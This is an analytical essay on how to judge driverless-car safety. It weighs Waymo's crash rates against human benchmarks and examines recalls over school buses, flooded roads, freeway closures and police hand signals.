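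Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this analysis in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes were 96 per cent less frequent than for human drivers. Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types.

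Waymo and IIHS reach similar conclusions, but both rely on mileage and crash reports from Waymo. Insurance claims are a partly separate check, because the other party in a crash has a financial reason to file one. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for human drivers in general, and injury claims were 92 per cent lower. Compared with people driving recent cars, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

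### Choosing the human drivers to compare

The size of Waymo's advantage depends on several judgements by the researchers, beginning with what counts as a crash. If Teoh and colleagues had counted only the 25 driverless Waymo crashes they were confident a person would report, the rate would have been 88 per cent below the human one. If they had counted all 372 driverless incidents left after their exclusions, it would have been 83 per cent above, though that comparison would be unfair because it would include Waymo's scratches but only those human crashes that were reported to the police. Counting only crashes in which an airbag deployed avoids most of the problem of deciding what to include, and Waymo's advantage on that measure is just as large.

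Researchers must also compare the number of crashed vehicles rather than the number of crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total, but a collision between a human driver and a robotaxi adds only one to the robotaxi fleet's total. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate with the lower figure would make its record look about 1.7 times as bad, relative to human drivers, as it is.

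Location matters even more. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rate in the IIHS study is 1.27. Waymo corrects for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. IIHS does not correct for unreported crashes and uses the whole urban area, including Oakland.

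Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 47 per cent below the IIHS figure for human drivers, compared with 90 per cent below Waymo's own benchmark. The IIHS comparison understates Waymo's advantage because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that the police may never hear about. Waymo's benchmark is closer to the ideal of comparing drivers on the same roads, though it needs more statistical modelling.

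Neither comparison fully matches the driving conditions of Waymo's cars and human drivers. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the crashes by human drivers. Waymo's cars may drive more on slow streets, where crashes do less damage. Nobody has the data on mileage by speed limit needed to correct for this.

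Many robotaxis also drive with nobody inside to be hurt, as in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28 per cent of fairly severe crashes caused an injury for driverless vehicles, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. Among driverless vehicles with passengers the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. Empty cars cannot explain the lower overall crash rate, or the lower number of airbag deployments, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

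Finally, the average human driver may be the wrong standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not by itself make a vehicle "safe". The new UN regulation requires a system to do at least as well as a competent driver. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but only in particular conflicts, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers travel. The average is still informative for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, since many of the trips robotaxis replace would have had an average driver.

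### What is known about other companies

Waymo's driving record does not show how safe driverless cars are in general. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to publish its driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors company, but could not calculate a crash rate.

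Some older mileage data exist for San Francisco, where Waymo and Cruise both had to report to the state. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used about a million driverless miles from Waymo and three quarters of a million from Cruise, and found a higher crash rate for Cruise. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

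Jang was able to include every company by comparing the types of crash they have instead of the number. Among driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human crashes, depending on which crashes Jang counted. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path also made up a smaller share. These shares don't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do, because one type's share can fall when other types become more frequent. Most of the data still come from Waymo, which accounts for 79 per cent of the driverless crashes under Jang's broader definition.

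Rear-end crashes provide a little more evidence about driverless vehicles other than Waymo's. Human drivers hit the car in front as often as another car hits them from behind. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the car in front only about once for every eight times another car hit them. Excluding Waymo, the ratio is about one to seven, but the sample is so small that the true ratio could be nearly one to two. Abrupt braking could also improve the ratio by causing other drivers to hit driverless vehicles more often, though Jang found no sign of this in the data.

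### New software and new cities

The 3/n rule assumes that all n miles come from the same system in the same kind of use. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, makes this point about Kalra and Paddock's argument in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. An automated driving system changes with every software release, and miles driven before an update are no evidence about any new fault the update introduces.

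Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that smaller groups would give less certain results, and that recent driving makes up most of the total. More than a third of its 271 million miles date from the first half of 2026. But the earliest results include too few crashes to show whether the software has improved. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles up to October 2023. That is lower than the current 0.67, but it is based on about three crashes, so the true rate could have been between 0.1 and 1.2.

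Waymo's successive updates allow a rough check on its newer software. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* that by the end of March 2026 Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles and estimated that its cars had been in 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Three months and 50.7 million miles later, the estimate was 841. The published percentages imply that Waymo's cars had between 80 and 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in those three months. This is consistent with the overall figure of 82 per cent, provided Waymo did not change its method between the two updates. The newest software was therefore probably not much worse on average than earlier versions.

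A single release is harder to judge. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Waymo would need about 14 million miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change with 95 per cent confidence. At 4 million miles a week, that would take more than three weeks with the update on every car. A fault that affected only cyclists would take much longer to show up in the total, and one that raised only the death rate could go undetected until after the next release.

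The cars and the cities change as well. In October 2026 Waymo announced a new version of its Ojai vehicle, which would begin carrying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas, the last of which is not in the published comparison. The results so far give some reason for optimism about new cities, since Waymo's rate of injury crashes is below the benchmark in all five cities compared, by 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco. But none of the five has much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to start.

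An average can also conceal a rare situation that the cars handle badly, and several recalls have involved such situations.

### Getting evidence before and during release

A more basic limitation is that a company has no driving record until its cars are on the road. If regulators demanded 275 million miles without a death before allowing a driverless service, the service could never start. But allowing it without other evidence would make passengers and pedestrians the test subjects. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and need other methods too.

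Simulation is one such method. The simulator in *TeraSim* (2025) generates realistic traffic instead of repeating fixed scenarios, so its users can estimate a crash rate. *TeraSim* ran about 6,000 tests of the planner in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated about four crashes per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. A rate that high shows, without a road test, that the planner isn't ready for public roads. But the simulator gave the planner the exact position of everything nearby, so the test did not cover perception. For a planner close to human performance, the estimate would also depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces rare behaviour.

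Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software would prevent many of the fatal crashes people cause. The simulations can't reveal crashes that only the software would cause, because records of human crashes don't include them.

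Staged release limits the harm while the record builds up. Waymo drove only 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022, then 2.5 million in 2023 and 13.5 million in 2024. At the human crash rates in the IIHS study, a new system ten times as dangerous as human drivers in every respect would cause about 15 injury crashes in its first million miles, but only about 0.2 fatal ones. The company would probably notice the problem before anyone died. Staged release gives this warning only if a system prone to fatal crashes also has more minor ones. A system that is excellent in slow traffic but at high speed occasionally fails to see a pedestrian could pass the early stages.

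Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled different release dates and found that introducing automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. This supports releasing a system known to be slightly safer, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a new system has reached that point.

The remaining reply is to keep measuring after release and to restrict the cars if the results get worse. Kalra and Paddock recommended rules that change as evidence comes in, starting with pilot projects. In the United States, the data are not yet good enough for this. The IIHS study appeared in July 2026, but its data end in December 2024, and it describes reading every crash description by hand as unsustainable. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present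 system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage every month, by place and by whether a person was supervising. They also want one standardised record per crash.

Software could do some of the work of reading crash descriptions. Jang used a large language model to classify them and checked its answers against fields that companies fill in separately. The model identified the type of crash correctly 74 per cent of the time, but its answers tended to follow the companies' version of events. In 26 crashes the recorded damage showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other party, but the model, working from the company's description, classified only 7 of them that way.

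## Whether evidence from known situations holds in unforeseen ones

All the evidence about an automated vehicle's safety comes from situations that people have recorded, imagined or met on the road, but the vehicle will also meet situations that nobody thought of. The five views differ most over what the evidence can show about those unforeseen situations.

Suppose a lorry has shed a load of mattresses across a city street and a shopkeeper is waving cars past over the pavement, a situation no developer planned for. People who favour learning expect the car to cope fairly well, because its model was trained on millions of scenes that have something in common with this one. People who insist on a specification have no particular expectation, because they think a test result carries over to a new input only if a written requirement covers both.

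Supporters of written rules expect the car to avoid the mattresses and the shopkeeper if it detects them, but they don't expect it to interpret the waving. People who rely on a safety argument ask which assumption the scene violates and whether the car or the company will detect the violation. People who judge by the driving record expect the fleet to handle strange scenes about as well as it has so far, because its past miles include many of them.

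### Many rare events and one total

A company could reasonably ignore the mattresses if they were the only such event. But suppose there are 1,000 kinds of event that the developers have not covered, and each occurs once per 100 million miles. Together they occur at a rate of

1,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 1/100,000

or once every 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter, about what Waymo drove in the second quarter of 2026, will meet about 500 of them. Repairing one kind removes 0.1 per cent of the total, or half an event per quarter.

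The developers would of course try to repair every kind they met. A kind that occurs at a rate of r per mile stays unseen over m miles with probability

e^(−rm)

Here rm is 0.5, so about 61 per cent of the kinds do not appear in the first quarter. If every repair works immediately, the developers deal with the other 39 per cent. After a year, 14 per cent are left.

Philip Koopman warned in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that the real world may be much harder to deal with, because events may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the very rare kinds are so numerous that together they make up a large share of the total. The table keeps the total at one event per 100,000 miles and divides it among more and more kinds.

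| Kinds of event | Miles between events of one kind | Kinds met in the first quarter | Events left after a quarter of repairs | Events left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 million | 393 | 61% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1 billion | 488 | 95% | 82% |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 499 | 99.5% | 98% |

In the last row, the developers repair about 500 kinds a quarter but barely reduce the total, because nearly every event is new. At that pace, they would take about 35 years to halve it. This can't be seen from the number of events in the first quarter, which is 500 in every row. Repetition is a better clue, because if the developers made no repairs for a quarter, about 90 kinds would occur at least twice in the first row and only about one in the last.

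A real fleet probably faces a mixture of common and rare surprises. It meets the common ones first, so repairs bring quick progress at first and slower progress later. Koopman concluded that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never reach acceptable safety if surprises are heavy-tailed. He wanted cars to detect unfamiliar situations and stay safe in them.

The table assumes that each kind needs its own fix, which advocates of learning would dispute. A model trained on a street full of mattresses may also cope with hay bales. Suppose the 100,000 kinds in the last row fall into 1,000 families of 100, and training on one member of a family fixes them all. Each family then turns up once per 100 million miles, which makes the last row the same as the first. Whether fleet data can fix the rare kinds depends largely on how big these families are, and nobody can determine that by inspecting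 the model.

Training can also make a system fail in situations it used to handle. If every repair for one kind of situation broke another that was equally common, failures would never become less frequent overall. Waymo's first recall over school buses shows that changing one part of the software can break something that used to work.

### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a school bus that was letting children off. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm extended on the left and its crossing arm extended in front. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and away past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October based on this one case, which it had learned of from the media. It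 thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo explained the behaviour in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the NHTSA form for its December recall of 3,067 vehicles. Its cars have features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In these incidents, a car had stopped or was stopping for a bus, but drove on because its software determined that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The features already existed, but they caused this behaviour only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.

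These facts suggest that the fault lay in the car's decision and the prediction behind it, since the car had recognised the bus well enough to start yielding. Waymo does not state whether its engineers had already specified that staying still for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way, so a missing requirement may also have contributed.

With fixed interfaces between modules, engineers can in principle update one module without assuring the whole system again. Ullrich and colleagues warn that this approach reaches its limits as prediction and planning come to depend on each other, because the car may behave wrongly even when every value passed between modules is permissible.

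Waymo's monitoring found the first known event, also on 22 September, without being prompted by a citation. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed software that no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying still. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta 6. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

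NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency has not published its total and that opening a query is not a finding against the company. According to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026), Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 and declined a request to restrict its cars near Austin's schools while children were getting on and off buses.

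None of these accounts mentions an injury. In a separate case in Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records one injury. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board have opened investigations, but the cause is not yet clear from the published facts.

### A short law with hard conditions

The law on school buses is short enough for a programmer to copy almost word for word:

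if a school bus has stopped, and its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, stay still

A tester can go through all eight combinations of this rule's three yes-or-no conditions in a minute, so it looks as definite as the anti-lock rule. But the car has to work out whether each condition holds from images and other sensor data. For a driver coming from a side street on the right of the bus, the stop arm is on the far side. The flashing red lights may belong to an ambulance behind the bus or be a reflection in a shop window.

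NHTSA ran into the same difficulty when it had to define what it was investigating. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload passengers, is doing so, or is finishing, and passing any bus whose stop arm is out. Only the last item depends on a single visible fact. To avoid the first, a driver has to recognise "behavior indicative of preparation", and the agency's one example is a stop arm that has begun to extend. A parent who drives past the school every morning would notice the bus slowing beside children with rucksacks, but would struggle to list every such sign.

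There are also exceptions, such as in many American states, where drivers on the other side of a divided road do not have to stop. A police officer may also wave traffic past a bus that has broken down with its stop arm out. NHTSA asked Waymo what criteria its software and remote assistants use to decide that a car may proceed despite a stopped bus, and whether its approach varies by location. People can get this wrong too. Wilson reports that a remote assistant in Michigan misidentified a school bus, which led to a violation.

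Nobody has a written procedure for recognising when the law applies. Legislators could leave that part of the semantic gap to drivers, who could already recognise a school bus.

The December recall nevertheless gives written rules some support. In the incidents that Waymo described, the car had already begun to yield, so a run-time monitor enforcing the one-line rule might have kept it yielding. Ullrich and colleagues want planning software to move beyond such rules, but in these incidents a blunt rule would have worked better than the software's subtler assessment of whether the car was in somebody's way. The same rule could hold a car in front of an ambulance that needed to get through, so engineers would still have to decide on the exceptions.

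### Flood water

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The water was too deep, but Waymo reported no injuries. It recalled 3,791 vehicles.

Perception gave the relevant warning here, so the published facts again suggest that the error was in the decision. The designers may have specified that a car should slow down for such water on faster roads, in which case the requirement was wrong. Or they may have required the car to stop, and the software did not meet that requirement.

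Waymo could act without settling this. On the same day, it narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May. Restricting the domain protects people even without a diagnosis, as keeping Volvo's animal detector in Sweden would have done, but only if the company can predict which roads will flood.

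### Freeway construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo had more persistent trouble on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026).

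In Phoenix the cars did not recognise the closure signs, which suggests a perception failure. Waymo says that in the Bay Area the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so the fault could lie in decision-making, perception or both. The company restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It reported no crashes or injuries.

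Waymo's remedy addressed both explanations. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered one. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The example calculation treats events as independent, but all the cars of one generation run much the same software, so a closure that confuses one car may well confuse the next. Five cars made the same mistake on a single day in Phoenix, and seven did in the Bay Area. A fleet can therefore go a long time without meeting one kind of event and then have several within hours, before anyone can fix the fault.

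In the autumn, cars drove into closed freeway lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited three cases of cars entering construction zones near Burlingame and one of a car trying to get past a highway patrol cruiser performing a traffic break.

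In a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, remembers being confused by his first one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because nothing else seemed sensible. The Waymo moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. A developer could easily have no requirement covering traffic breaks, though it is unclear from the published accounts whether Waymo had one.

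California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the country. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over a problem with closed lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries. It was still developing a remedy, so the cars are staying off freeways for now.

The accounts do not show whether the June repair failed. Waymo described the later events only as unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving, and the accounts do not give freeway mileage from before and after the repair. If the cars drove ten times as far on freeways in the autumn as in the spring, 11 incidents after the repair would be a lower rate per mile than 13 before it.

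### A police officer out of sight

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, for junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Reports do not make clear whether anyone was hurt. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

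The car followed the officer at first, so it must have responded to the signals in some way. The facts do not show whether perception, decision-making or a missing requirement explains its later behavior. The software may have lost track of the officer, or it may have kept track and judged that the instruction no longer applied. Or the developers may never have specified how long an instruction lasts once the person who gave it is out of sight.

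Hogan raises further cases, such as a member of the public waving a car through a red light, or a police diversion onto a freeway the car is not allowed to use. He sees driving as social behaviour as well as rule-following, and expects companies to solve such problems one at a time, "recall by recall". This could work if the families are large, but if they are small it becomes the endless cycle that Koopman described.

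### Recalls alongside a low crash rate

Waymo reported no injuries in four of these five recalls, and the fifth is unclear. Its published rate of injury crashes is 82 per cent below its benchmark for human drivers. People who judge by the record can fairly point out that this rate already includes any surprises the cars met on the roads it covers. At the invented rate of one surprise per 100,000 miles, Waymo's fleet would have had about 2,700 surprises in 271 million miles, and it had about 180 injury crashes in that distance. Even if surprises had caused all of those crashes, at least 14 out of 15 surprises would have ended without an injury.

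But the crash comparison excludes freeways, so it is no answer to California's concern about people working in a closed freeway lane.

The rate is also not sensitive enough to show whether the cars are safe around school buses. Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 violations between them. If each carried a 1 per cent chance of hitting a child, which most parents would consider appalling, the expected number of injured children would be 0.25, and nobody could detect that among 180 injury crashes.

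Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, so a comparison with them would help. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often they do so before deciding on the recall, but the company gave no figures in its filing. NHTSA has asked how many times each Waymo vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus. With that number, it could calculate violations per encounter and compare that rate with the human one.

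The recalls are weak evidence about the rarest situations, because a fleet's most frequent failures show up first and the recalls are a sample of those. School buses, roadworks and police officers appear in ordinary driving manuals. Waymo's cars drove roughly 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known school bus event and the end of the update, and the company counted 12 citations. That is one citation per 1.3 million miles, so the school bus problem was about 75 times as common as any single kind in the example.

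These recalls give reason to doubt that every repair works the first time, as the table assumes. If only half of the repairs succeeded, a year's work on 1,000 kinds would leave 37 per cent of the events instead of 14. Some failures may also be much worse than any in these recalls. A single crash like the one that led Cruise to stop driverless operation can outweigh many harmless events.

### Findings that would favour each view

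The strongest evidence for learning would be a repair that also helped in situations the developers had not worked on. If retraining on construction cones in Phoenix also reduced mistakes at closures in other cities, and at lanes blocked by crashes or fallen trees, then one repair would cover a large family of situations. To show this, Waymo would have to publish incidents per encounter for several kinds of event, before and after each release. The return of closed-lane incidents is only weak evidence against broad generalisation, because their causes and the mileage are missing.

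The case for a specification would be stronger if investigators traced incidents to missing requirements that a careful team could have written in advance. The flooded road is a plausible example, because a rule to stop for water of unknown depth isn't hard to write. The case would be weaker if NHTSA finds that the later school bus incidents came from software that did not recognise the bus, since the law already contains the requirement and nobody can write the missing specification of how to recognise a school bus.

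The opposite finding, that the software had recognised the bus, the lights and the stop arm and drove on anyway, would support written rules, because a checker could then have stopped the car. On the published facts, the school bus cases before the fix and the flooded road fit this pattern. The missed closure signs in Phoenix do not, because a checker with the same perception would have missed them too.

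A safety argument should lead a company to notice a failed assumption before anyone is hurt, restrict the cars, and lift the restriction only when it has good evidence. Waymo did much of this. It restricted its cars on the day of the flood and after both sets of construction-zone events, and its own monitoring found the first school bus event. The requirement for good evidence before lifting a restriction is harder to meet. Waymo was back on freeways within weeks of its June recall, and in November a regulator barred it from California's freeways, after which it withdrew from the rest. Its safety case for the June return would show whether its evidence covered closures unlike those in Phoenix and the Bay Area, or only a repeat of them.

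The driving record would become more persuasive if the injury rate stayed low as Waymo entered snowy cities and resumed freeway driving, with enough miles in those conditions to measure it. The strongest evidence against this view would be a serious kind of crash that nothing in the earlier record suggested, especially if it recurred across the fleet before the company could respond.
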